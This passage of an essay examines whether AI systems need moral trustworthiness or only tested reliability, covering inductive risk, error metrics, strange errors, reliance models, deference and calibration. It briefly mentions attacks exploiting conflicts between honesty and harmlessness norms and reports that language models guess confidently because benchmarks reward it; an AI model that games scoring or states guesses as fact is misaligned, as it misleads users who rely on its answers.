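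General-purpose models raise a harder problem because people use them for tasks that nobody listed in advance. Developers build them mainly by training them on large amounts of data with no single task in mind. GPT-3, an early large language model, came with scores for tasks such as translation, question answering and filling in missing words. These scores gave a general idea of its ability, but a tenant could not use them to judge how well it would interpret a clause in her lease. Testers can test a model on any particular task, but not on every task, and much of these models' value comes from handling requests that nobody has tested.

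Dorsch and Deroy anticipated part of this objection in a footnote. Someone might say that a morally trustworthy machine is one that people could justifiably use for new tasks, as the woman lets her partner cut her hair. They answer that this would mean deploying a system without the training it needs, which would be bad engineering and, to their knowledge, would violate ethical codes. They therefore doubt that the possibility matters in practice.

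Their answer is still good advice for organisations that make high-stakes decisions. A county that wanted a chatbot to score reports of child abuse should first test it on past reports with known outcomes. But whether anyone has tested a system on the task matters more than whether developers trained it for the task, which is the footnote's criterion. By testing on a thousand of its own past cases, a hospital can learn as much about the reliability of a general-purpose model as about that of a purpose-built program. Dorsch and Deroy's argument therefore extends to general-purpose models that someone has tested in this way.

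It does not cover most everyday use. People often put untested questions to chatbots, and telling them to stop would achieve little. The critic adds that even people who want to use these models only when little is at stake may not be able to. A tool for screening reports of child abuse is clearly high-stakes, but a single chatbot may write a birthday poem and answer a question about chest pain. So many parties help build and supply a modern system that perhaps none of them understands both the system and the problem it is solving.

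Users of general-purpose models thus lack evidence, much as the woman does about her partner's haircuts, but it does not follow that they need a machine with a moral character. She can predict how he will behave because she has seen him do other unfamiliar things carefully, stop when unsure and admit mistakes. In another footnote, Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that such a person is reliable at keeping to certain norms. Researchers can test whether a chatbot has comparable habits, such as admitting ignorance or asking for missing details, on tasks chosen to be unfamiliar to it. The results would be evidence of how reliably it handles new requests, and users could act on them without deciding whether it means well.

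Defenders of moral trust could reply that a system's behaviour in tests may not last. A person who values honesty will probably stay honest in situations nobody foresaw, whereas a system that only conforms to a norm may not. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* gives the example of attacks that exploit conflicts between the norms a system follows, such as honesty and harmlessness. The worry is greater for AI agents that act without a person reviewing each step. But good motives would help users here because they predict good behaviour, and any other feature that predicted it equally well would help as much. People would also still need evidence to tell a machine with good motives from one that only seemed to have them.

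### Choosing what to measure

The critic also asked who chooses the reliability scores, drawing on the philosopher Robert Nozick's distinction between bias in applying a standard and bias in choosing one. A bank that demands a payslip only from applicants of one group applies its standard unevenly. If it demands one from everyone because it expects this to exclude that group, it applies the standard evenly but has chosen it unfairly.

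Bias in the choice of standards is hard to detect with statistics. Nozick discussed graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which in the 1970s accepted a much lower percentage of female applicants than of male applicants. Each department accepted women and men at about the same rate, but women applied mostly to departments that rejected most applicants. Nozick pointed out that these figures could not show why those departments had so few places. The university might have given them less money because so many of their students were women. He did not claim that it had, but said that finding out would take a different kind of inquiry.

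Reliability scores can hide similar choices, because sometimes no score is neutral between groups. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 families in each of two neighbourhoods. A child is in danger in 200 of the families in the first neighbourhood and 100 in the second. In both, the tool flags 80% of the families where a child is in danger and 10% of the others, so its error rates are equal. In the first neighbourhood it correctly flags 160 families and wrongly flags 80, so two-thirds of its flags are correct. In the second it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 90, so most of its flags are wrong. Researchers have proved that, except in trivial cases, a tool cannot equalise both error rates and the share of correct flags across groups, so choosing which of these to equalise means choosing how to distribute the errors.

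The critic suggests that people could trust engineers, lawyers and regulators to choose the right scores, or judge how well institutions such as courts and markets have chosen them. A morally sensitive machine might also give some assurance in case the scores were wrong. But the Allegheny tool does not choose the outcome its developers test it against. Moral sensitivity would reassure users only if the machine could refuse or correct a bad measure, and someone would have to choose another measure to test how well it did so. The objection shows that users need to morally appraise the people who choose the scores, but not the system.

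Philosophers of science make a more general argument, called the argument from inductive risk, that measures of error involve value judgments. In the version given in *Inductive Risk*, the practical consequences of error should influence how much evidence scientists require before they accept a hypothesis, because scientific inferences can always be wrong. For example, someone testing whether a chemical causes cancer has to decide how strong a statistical result to require. Requiring a stronger result means wrongly blaming fewer harmless chemicals but missing more dangerous ones, and the data cannot show which mistake is worse.

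The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson has applied this argument to machine learning. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg reports Johnson's example of a program that recognises human shapes. People would accept more mistakes from it if it switched on office lights than if it helped a self-driving car avoid collisions.

The F1 score shows how a technical measure can conceal a judgment of this kind. It combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases that the system flags:

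F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 referrals involve a child in danger. System A flags 90 of them and raises 80 false alarms, while system B flags 60 and raises 20. Both have an F1 of about 0.67. B makes fewer mistakes, 60 against A's 90, but it misses 40 children and A misses only 10. People who think that missing a child is more than twice as bad as a needless investigation should prefer A, and those who think it less than twice as bad should prefer B. Neither F1 nor a count of mistakes can settle which of them is right.

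In 1956, Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known reply to the argument from inductive risk. He held that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and leave others to weigh the consequences of acting on it. Dorsch and Deroy's proposal fits this reply well, because if a tool gives a probability instead of a verdict, the screener or the county can decide how much risk justifies an investigation.

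But reporting probabilities does not remove every value judgment, because developers must still decide what to predict and how to penalise errors during training. Sterkenburg thinks Johnson's wider case against value-free algorithms is too hasty, since many design choices do serve accuracy, but he also finds that practical considerations always play a part. For example, the engineers of an early program for reading handwritten digits used the average squared error because their training method could not work with a simple count of mistakes. Sterkenburg does not try to rebut the argument from inductive risk. Sullivan, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, argues that inductive risk also raises the standard to which researchers should validate a model.

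If these arguments are right, reliability is not a purely technical standard, but it may still be the right standard for the system. A machine that understood moral norms might have a view on how bad a needless investigation is compared with missing a child at risk. But it would have no authority to impose that view on Allegheny County, whose officials have to defend their choice to the public.

### Errors that nobody expects

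Error counts also leave out what the errors are like. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, imagine an oncologist who gets 950 judgments in 1,000 right and an AI system that gets 990 right. The oncologist says that a patient is eligible for chemotherapy, but the system classifies her as ineligible. Rathkopf and Heinrichs deny that the system's higher accuracy alone makes its answer better justified.

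In an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, Roger is almost always right about which photographs show cubes, but occasionally he calls a cube something like a hippopotamus. Such a mistake would make people doubt that his other judgments about cubes were well justified. Image classifiers have made similar mistakes. In a famous case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to people, but the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% probability. Unaltered photographs can also cause such mistakes, and researchers have collected many that do.

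Rathkopf and Heinrichs call a mistake a strange error if it results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and if it would strike them as wildly wrong if they knew the correct answer. People seldom need to think about what kinds of mistake a human expert makes, because they make the same kinds themselves. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that assuming this also holds for machines is a subtle way of treating machines as human.

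Someone who thinks reliability is enough can accept most of this. The oncologist makes 50 errors in 1,000 and the system makes 10, so the system does less harm overall unless its errors are on average at least five times as harmful. Strange errors are also not always dangerous. Anyone looking at the picture will ignore the word "hippopotamus", whereas a plausible but wrong diagnosis may go unnoticed. If a system is prone to wild mistakes in cases its tests did not include, it is less reliable, on Goldman's definition, than its test results suggest.

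Such errors are hard to find beforehand. If a system makes no disastrous error in 1,000 randomly chosen test cases, its rate of disastrous errors could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by the usual statistical standard. A confidence score may not reveal them either, since the classifier reported 99% confidence in the label "gibbon". This is a problem for Dorsch and Deroy's proposal, because a user who relied on the score would follow the system when it was badly wrong. The examples come from older image classifiers, so only tests can show how often current systems make such errors.

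Humphreys suggested limiting how strange a model's errors can be. Scientists would measure how similar different labels seem to people and choose a maximum distance, δ. A model would count as reliable only if no input could produce an output further than δ from the correct label. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that testing can never prove that no such input exists, and that a strict limit might lead hospitals to discard an accurate model that occasionally makes strange errors in favour of one that makes more errors but no strange ones.

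Another approach is to look for evidence of reliability beyond error counts. Durán and Pozzi describe a view called computational reliabilism, whose supporters accept that people often cannot see how a model reaches its results. They look instead at whether the system is technically robust, whether it fits established scientific practice with computers, and how scientists come to accept its results. These checks would not reveal a particular strange error in advance, but they give people more evidence than a success rate does.

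Since nobody can predict which strange errors a system will make, Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that sometimes nobody will be to blame for a particular error. They therefore recommend exploring ways to compensate victims that do not depend on finding someone to blame. But developers and hospitals now know that strange errors happen, and are to blame if they ignore the risk or hide it from patients. Rathkopf and Heinrichs call for better study of errors and for moral appraisal of those who build and use the system. They oppose morally appraising the machine itself and reject "trustworthy AI" as a goal.

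### Skill, understanding and answerability

Even with well-chosen measures and few strange errors, people would still have to decide which tasks to hand over. They may have reason to keep doing some of them, or at least to remain able to. Buijsman (2025) links losing competence at a task to losing autonomy, particularly when people can no longer judge their own competence, because this makes it harder to achieve their goals. Suggested remedies include training, making a system's failures easier to see, and "positive friction", or obstacles that make people stop and think.

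Part of this concern is about reliability over a longer period. Dorsch and Deroy count on screeners to notice things the tool cannot, such as a caller's motive for making a report. If screeners who use the tool for years lose that ability, the county will make worse decisions even if the tool stays just as accurate. Repeated tests of the tool and its users together could detect this decline, which a test of the tool alone would miss. Losing a skill may not matter where it is not needed as a safeguard, as with starting a car engine with a crank.

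Some abilities, however, such as moral judgment, seem worth keeping for their own sake. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) consider the risk that people who take moral advice from machines will lose moral skill. They argue that people's motives improve when something inspires them to act morally, not when it merely tells them what to do, and that designers should therefore build artificial moral advisers to inspire their users. On this view, someone who obeyed an infallible adviser would always act rightly without becoming a better person.

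A system's accuracy also does not settle whether an institution may use it for a particular decision. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness and machine learning, treats this as a separate question from whether the system favours some groups over others. Even if the Allegheny tool were right 99 times in 100, a family under investigation could still reasonably ask who had decided to investigate them, why, and who would reconsider if the records were mistaken.

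A person can answer them even if the machine is not answerable. A doctor cannot repeat a laboratory's blood test by hand, but she can explain why she ordered it and why it is dependable, and she can order another if the result looks wrong. Similarly, a screener can answer for a decision based partly on a score if she understands what the score measures and has the authority and time to overrule it. This gives people a reason to limit how they use the tool and to hold screeners, supervisors and the county to account, but they do not need to judge the tool morally to do so.

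That would change if the system replaced the person who answers for the decision. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* argues that conforming to norms is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. Responsible people sometimes break norms, and they remain responsible because others can get them to see their mistake and respond appropriately. Dorsch and Deroy similarly think the purpose of blame is to shape a person's conscience, so blaming a machine that has none is a mistake. If a judge must be someone who can recognise a wrong and answer for it, even a perfectly accurate machine could not be a judge unless it were also a moral agent. Reliability would not be enough for that role, and people would need to appraise the system itself. Dorsch and Deroy's argument does not cover such cases, because it concerns systems that advise the people who decide.

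## Decision models of how much reliance is rational

A person who answers for a decision still has to settle how far to follow a system's advice. Researchers commonly hold people to a standard they call appropriate reliance: follow the system when it is right, and your own judgment when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned this standard into a measurement. They ask people to answer a question alone, show them the AI's advice, and let them change their answer. The researchers then calculate two ratios:

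- Relative AI reliance: of the times a person was wrong and received correct advice, the share in which they switched to it.
- Relative self-reliance: of the times a person was right and received incorrect advice, the share in which they kept their own answer.

Someone who accepts 12 of 20 useful corrections and resists 7 of 10 misleading ones scores 0.6 and 0.7. Without knowing what the person answered before seeing the advice, researchers cannot tell whether the person followed it or already agreed with it. They also cannot tell whether a doctor dropped a correct diagnosis because of the advice or would have missed the disease anyway.

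Schemmer and colleagues describe a perfect score on both ratios as a theoretical goal, because some of a system's errors are random and a person cannot learn to recognise them. Their formal definition of appropriate reliance instead requires the person to do better with the system's advice than either the person or the system does alone. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) and found three competing views of appropriate reliance.

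### Judging reliance without hindsight

Nobody can use the common standard to make a decision, because it depends on whether the AI's output was correct, which people learn only later. As Ferrario notes, a doctor who already knew whether a prediction was correct would not need the prediction. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the example of an AI system that makes the same recommendation on two loan applications with identical details. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By this standard, a banker who followed the system both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, although she had no way to tell the cases apart.

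The paper proposes judging reliance by people's strategy instead of the outcome. Reliance is appropriate if people follow whichever party they can expect to do better, given what they know. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system 99.999% of the time, an uncertain person should follow the system, and doing so is still appropriate in the rare case where it fails. Knowing more about the case can change whether to follow the system. Photographers usually leave a camera's exposure on automatic, but experienced ones override it in snow, where they know it tends to go wrong.

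Even reliance that is perfect in hindsight may not produce good decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with 80% and 50% accuracy. They use a system that is right 10% of the time but gives evidence that lets them recognise its correct answers. Both accept those answers and otherwise decide for themselves, so Avery can expect to get 82% right and Blake 55%. Their reliance is equally good, and almost perfect by the common standard, but Blake is still wrong nearly half the time.

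The hindsight measure is still useful in experiments, where researchers know the answers. But when the advice is usually right, people can raise their overall score just by following it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice, but did not measurably improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

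### A rational benchmark

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often people follow a system from how well they choose when to follow it. They define a person's reliance level as

γ = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer).

Cases where the person and the AI agree do not count, because following the AI and ignoring it lead to the same answer. Guo and colleagues compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each is to be right in cases of that kind, and picks the better one. The appropriate level of reliance is how often this decision-maker picks the AI's answer. Picking it more often is over-reliance, and less often is under-reliance.

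Suppose a doctor and a program disagree on each of 100 scans about whether it shows a disease, so exactly one of them is right each time. Half the scans are clear and half are blurred. The program is right on 80% of the clear scans and 40% of the blurred ones.

| Policy | Clear scans on which she follows the program | Blurred scans on which she follows it | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
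| Always follow her own judgment | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Always follow the program | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Ideal choice | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| Best choice if she follows it 60 times | 50 | 10 | 68 |
| What she actually does | 35 | 25 | 56 |

The doctor follows the program 60 times when the ideal is 50, but this over-reliance accounts for only 2 of the 14 correct answers she loses compared with the ideal. Guo and colleagues call those 2 reliance loss. She loses the other 12 because she follows the program on the wrong scans, which they call discrimination loss. If she cut her reliance to 50 scans but chose them at random, she could expect only 50 correct answers. She would do better to follow the program every time.

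This distinction explains two findings in earlier research that seemed to conflict. People assisted by AI often did worse than the AI alone, which suggested that they relied on it too little. But when researchers applied the common standard, most of the losses came from accepting bad advice, which suggested that people relied on it too much. Both results are to be expected if people are poor at telling good advice from bad.

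Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suspected that the AI's explanations failed to help because they made people rely on it too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their performance very little. Following the AI on the wrong questions lowered it much more. If so, warning people to trust the AI less would do little good, and showing them where it tends to fail might do more.

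One reason for caution is how Guo and colleagues estimated the ideal. An experiment rarely contains enough similar cases to show how likely each answer was to be right, so for their main results they treated the outcomes in the data as if the ideal decision-maker could have foreseen them. This brings back some of the hindsight they wanted to remove and makes people's choices look worse than they were. They report reaching the same conclusions with a stricter method, which groups similar cases and estimates a lower ideal.

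### When to check an answer

Guo and colleagues' model assumes that the person has their own answer as well as the system's. Often the user has only the system's answer and has to decide whether to check it. A simple model of that decision needs four quantities: the probability *p* that the answer is right, the loss *L* from acting on a wrong answer, the cost *c* of a check, and the probability *d* that the check catches an error if there is one.

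Accepting the answer unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. Checking it costs *c* plus the expected loss from the errors that the check misses, (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*. Accepting it unchecked is therefore cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*dL* < *c*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *c*/(*dL*).

Suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI system to read invoices. An undetected error costs £1,000, and checking an answer takes £20 of her time. If her checks catch every error, she should accept answers unchecked only when they are more than 98% likely to be right. If they catch half, the threshold falls to 96%. The table gives the expected cost per invoice.

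| Chance the answer is right | Accept unchecked | Check, catching every error | Check, catching half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | £10 | £20 | £25 |
| 97% | £30 | £20 | £35 |
| 90% | £100 | £20 | £70 |

A worse checker should accept answers from a less reliable system because her checks catch fewer errors for the same £20. When the system is right 97% of the time, a perfect checker should check every invoice, at a cost of £20 per invoice. Someone who catches only half the errors should not check, but she then faces an expected loss of £30 per invoice. If she caught fewer than 2% of errors, checking would never be worth the cost, however unreliable the system was. Her lower threshold therefore does not mean that she can safely rely on the system more.

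She must also decide whether to use the system at all. Suppose reading an invoice herself takes £40 of her time and she gets 2% of them wrong, so that the expected cost per invoice, including errors, is £60. When the system is 97% reliable, using it is cheaper whether she checks well or badly. When it is 90% reliable, using it is still worthwhile if she catches every error. If she catches only half, the cheapest way to use it costs £70, so she should read the invoices herself. An organisation that justifies using a weak system by saying that staff will check its output needs to know what share of the errors they catch.

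The reliability required rises quickly with the stakes. If an error cost £100,000 and a perfect check still cost £20, the user should accept an answer unchecked only if its chance of being wrong was below 2 in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a system is that reliable would take about 15,000 test cases without an error.

The model leaves out some costs and benefits of checking. A checker may reject correct answers. Suppose the bookkeeper catches every error but also wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, and each wrongful rejection costs £500. When the system is right 97% of the time, her checks cost nearly £30 per invoice and save barely more than that. But checks also show how reliable the system is and whether that has changed, so it can make sense to check a random sample of answers even when no single check is worth its cost. Finally, *p* is the chance that the particular answer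 is right, which may differ greatly from the system's average accuracy.

An AI system can make checking faster or more effective by giving the user the right evidence. In an example from *In Search of Verifiability*, a system gives the answer that a maze has a solution. Someone who sees only the answer would have to solve the maze to check it, but someone who also sees the proposed path can trace it quickly. A faulty path does not prove that the maze has no solution, though. Many explanations do not help in this way. If a program classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words that influenced the classification, the reader may see praise for the special effects and miss the reviewer's conclusion that the film was terrible.

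### When two are better than one

A check gives a person the chance to correct a system, and sometimes the system corrects the person. Researchers speak of complementarity when a person and a system together do better than either would alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it by comparing average errors:

error(pair) < min{error(person), error(system)}.

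The pair can also settle on an answer that neither started with, for example by averaging their forecasts or by discussing a case and reaching a new diagnosis.

Complementarity is an appealing goal, but Ferrario and colleagues think it is a poor standard by itself. People can establish it only after they know the correct answers, so a doctor cannot use it to decide what to do with the patient in front of her. It is also relative, so an unskilled person and a bad system achieve it if they perform slightly less badly together than either does alone. Overall success can hide worse results for some groups, and the measure ignores the size of the improvement and the effort it took. Complementarity is also hard to achieve in practice.

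They therefore propose treating past complementarity as evidence that a person and a system working together in a fixed way are a reliable process. Computational reliabilism looks for evidence of a system's reliability beyond error counts, and this proposal extends it to the pair. The evidence is meant mainly for third parties, such as patients and managers, who must decide whether to accept what the pair produces. In one example, Jack, a mathematics student, uses a free chatbot that often makes plausible mistakes. He makes it show alternative calculations, tests unusual cases and compares its work with his textbooks. His friend Lloyd, who has forgotten his homework, has some reason to accept the result because Jack and the chatbot have regularly corrected each other.

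Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge that complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A person who accepts every answer from a system that never makes mistakes is following a reliable process, even though the pair can't do better than the system alone. Lloyd, meanwhile, cares about how often the pair is right. If Jack alone solves 50% of the problems, the chatbot 40% and the two together 55%, they achieve complementarity, but nearly half of the homework Lloyd hands in will be wrong. Comparing the pair with each member alone is more useful to someone deciding whether to keep both the person and the system.

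That decision also depends on cost. In another of their examples, Clarice, a forensic examiner, uses a program to compare the voices in robbery calls with those of suspects. She and the program are each so accurate that working together improves the results only slightly, but every extra round of comparison takes up scarce time, and she must document it for the court. Ferrario and colleagues measure whether such an improvement is worth having by

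net gain = reduction in error − λ × cost of working together,

where λ is the smallest reduction in error that the institution will accept for each unit of cost.

The checking rule is a special case in which 1/*L* serves as λ, because a check is worthwhile if it prevents more than 1/*L* errors per pound spent. This casts doubt on Ferrario and colleagues' suggestion that high-risk institutions such as hospitals would set λ high because they treat interaction as expensive. Scarce staff are a reason to set λ high, but preventing serious errors justifies more work, which is a reason to set it low. Putting a cost on an error is also partly a value judgment, as the argument from inductive risk implies.

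### Replacing or weighing one's own reasons

Philosophers disagree about what experts should do with their own reasons when they consult a more reliable AI system. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers two views. According to preemptionism, the system's answer should replace the expert's own reasons. According to the total-evidence view, the expert should weigh the answer together with those reasons.

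The main case for preemptionism is the track-record argument, which Lange credits to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If a source is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its answers, and any compromise between its judgment and yours risks making you less accurate. The argument applies most easily to someone who knows nothing about the subject, but it is also meant to cover a competent doctor if the program is better than she is.

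Lange objects that even an excellent source may not have considered something the user knows. He thinks this danger is greater with AI because, when a system is successful and opaque, people may assume it has taken everything into account. People surrounded by information selected by algorithms may also find it hard to notice that a source has become unreliable. A doctor who replaces her reasons with an unexplained verdict no longer understands why she believes the diagnosis. Lange adds that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn the user. This is truer of image classifiers than of chatbots, which can express doubt and give reasons, though not always good ones.

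Lange therefore defends a total-evidence view, but the rule he draws from it is to defer to the system unless one of four conditions holds:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In practice this rule is close to preemptionism. A preemptionist could accept the first two conditions, because they describe cases where the system may not be more reliable than the user. The disagreement is about what a user's own opinion adds when the system is working normally.

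That depends on whether the user and the system make the same mistakes. Suppose a program answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a doctor 80%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both are right in 72, only the program in 18, only the doctor in 8, and neither in 2. When they disagree, the program is right in 18 cases out of 26, or 69%, so without other evidence the doctor should follow it, as the preemptionist says. But she can still use her own opinion to judge how confident to be. When they agree, they are right in 72 cases out of 74, or 97%. If she accepts an answer without checking it only when it is more than 96% likely to be right, she should accept the answers she agrees with and check the rest. If she replaced her own reasons completely with the program's answer, she would treat every answer as 90% reliable, whether or not she agreed with it.

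Correlated errors can reverse the result. Suppose the doctor is wrong in all 10 cases where the program is wrong, and in 10 others. Then the program is right whenever they disagree, so she would do best to defer to it completely. When they agree, they are right in only 80 of 90 cases, or 89%, so her agreement should make her slightly less confident than the program's record alone would. Errors may overlap like this if the program learned from the labels of doctors trained as she was, or if she sees its answer before forming her own.

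The best reason to overrule a more reliable source is having relevant information that it lacks. If the doctor knows about an earlier operation that could explain a shadow on the scan, and the program receives only the image, its 90% record may not apply to this patient. She may not know how the program works, but she can often find out what information it receives. But people may be too quick to think that their case is special. In yes-or-no cases, overruling the program improves accuracy only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it, and a hospital can check this by recording the results.

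Whether people should replace their own judgment with the AI's or weigh the two together is therefore partly an empirical question. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker gained very little from seeing people's answers, so participants would have lost almost nothing by deferring to it completely. In the law school admission test experiment, people's answers could have added much more, provided they knew when to trust themselves over the AI.

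### Deferring on moral questions

The track-record argument depends on a record of right and wrong answers. Later tests can show whether a doctor or a program was right about a scan, but moral questions have no set of answers that everyone accepts, and some may have no single correct answer. *In Search of Verifiability* describes a similar distinction drawn by psychologists who study group decisions. Some tasks, such as mathematical puzzles, have a demonstrably correct answer, while on matters of judgment a group succeeds by reaching consensus.

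A woman might have to decide whether to move her father, who has dementia, into a care home against his wishes. Researchers could test how well an AI system predicts his risk of a fall or the cost of his care, but they could not test in the same way how well it weighs his wish to stay at home against his safety. She has no agreed value for *p* for that part of the system's advice. She has none for *L* either, because how bad a mistake would be depends on the same moral question.

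The available substitutes do not measure reliability directly. A developer could test how often a system agrees with professional ethicists or with the public, but either group may be wrong. Consistency sets an upper limit on reliability. If a system reverses its answer to 40% of yes-or-no questions when they are reworded without changing their meaning, it can be right at most 80% of the time, because one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong. But consistency does not show that a system is reliable, because it may give the same wrong answer to both wordings.

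People may instead choose an adviser that shares their values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies how people choose between AI advisers that agree with them about what to do, about why, or both. It cites earlier findings that AI advice influences people's moral judgments even when the advice is inconsistent, and that people look less closely at a system's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. If the woman picks an adviser because it agrees with her, it will probably share her mistakes, like the program whose errors overlap with the doctor's, so its agreement is weak evidence that she is right.

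Without an agreed track record, the main argument for replacing one's own reasons with a system's verdict fails, but the woman can still learn from the reasons the system gives. If it suggests that regular respite care might let her father stay at home, she can judge that suggestion herself, whatever the system's record, but she should give much less weight to a bare verdict that she ought to move him.

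People defer to wise friends on moral questions, and a user could get some evidence that a chatbot deserves similar deference by seeing how often its past advice seemed right on reflection. The evidence would be stronger if she had often disagreed with the advice at first and later changed her mind. But she would be using her own moral judgment to score the advice, so the record could not show, independently of that judgment, that the chatbot is the better judge when they still disagree.

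## Tests of how reliable AI systems are

For the many questions that have agreed answers, testers can count how often an AI system is right. They can't do this for a question like whether a father belongs in a care home. Each result describes one set of cases, tested in one way. Users want to know how likely the system is to be right about their own case, and some test results are much better guides to that than others.

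### Precision, recall and F1

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a program's flags that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that it flags. The harmonic mean is low if either value is low.

Suppose a hospital tests a program on 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a tumour. The program finds 80 of the tumours and raises 40 false alarms. At a second hospital, only 20 scans in 1,000 show a tumour. The program finds the same share of tumours there and raises false alarms on the same share of healthy scans.

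| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours found | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
| False alarms | 40 | about 44 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 67% | 27% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

At the second hospital, most of the program's flags are wrong because tumours are rarer there, even though it reads scans as well as before. A doctor there who had seen only the F1 score from the first hospital would rely on the flags far too much.

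She could not tell from an F1 score which flags to doubt, even if the score came from her own hospital. F1 is calculated over many cases, so it does not measure a model's confidence in any one of them, though Dorsch and Deroy treat it as a measure of confidence. A program with an F1 of 0.73 might assign 99% confidence to one flag and 55% to the next.

### Calibration error and discrimination

To test whether a system's confidence is calibrated, researchers sort its answers into groups by stated confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

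calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a system gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The first group has a gap of 15 percentage points and the second has none, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15, or 9 points.

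A system can have no calibration error and still not help users choose which answers to follow, like the earlier hypothetical system that gave 75% confidence in everything. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The system that gave 75% confidence in everything scores 0.5, and the version that split the same answers between 95% and 55% confidence scores about 0.77.

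The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better. The two versions score about 0.19 and 0.15.

### Why language models guess

Developers first train a language model to predict a large body of text and then refine it to be more useful. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the first stage tends to produce calibrated models, because a model that was consistently too sure or too unsure could improve its predictions by adjusting its confidence. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage, but less so after the refinement.

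Calibration at this stage does not prevent false statements. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong after the first stage. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

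A model could avoid such errors by saying it does not know, but the usual scoring rules discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the other gave at most partial credit.

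They propose that each test state a confidence target, *t*, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure expects to lose a point by answering and should abstain. The bookkeeper's rule for accepting invoices unchecked has the same form, and there the right threshold depended on the cost of an error. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would vary with the user and the task, but think that even an arbitrary target would help if the instructions stated it. Their argument shows why guessing pays, but not how much less models would guess if the scoring changed.

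Models also seldom hedge, even when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time and answers without one 40.2%. This difference was too small to be much use in separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). Some questions left out information needed to answer them, and only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to these questions mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. The error rates depend on the questions chosen for the test, and models might do better if asked for a numerical confidence than when left to hedge unprompted. Even so, the lack of a hedge is not good evidence that an answer is right.

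### Repeated runs and long tasks

An AI agent carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. It may succeed at a task once and fail at the same task the next time, and an average success rate doesn't show how often this happens. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their runs on a set of 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 60 tasks, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If testers run every task five times, A solves 60 tasks all five times. B, on average, solves only about 8 tasks all five times, but about 99 at least once.

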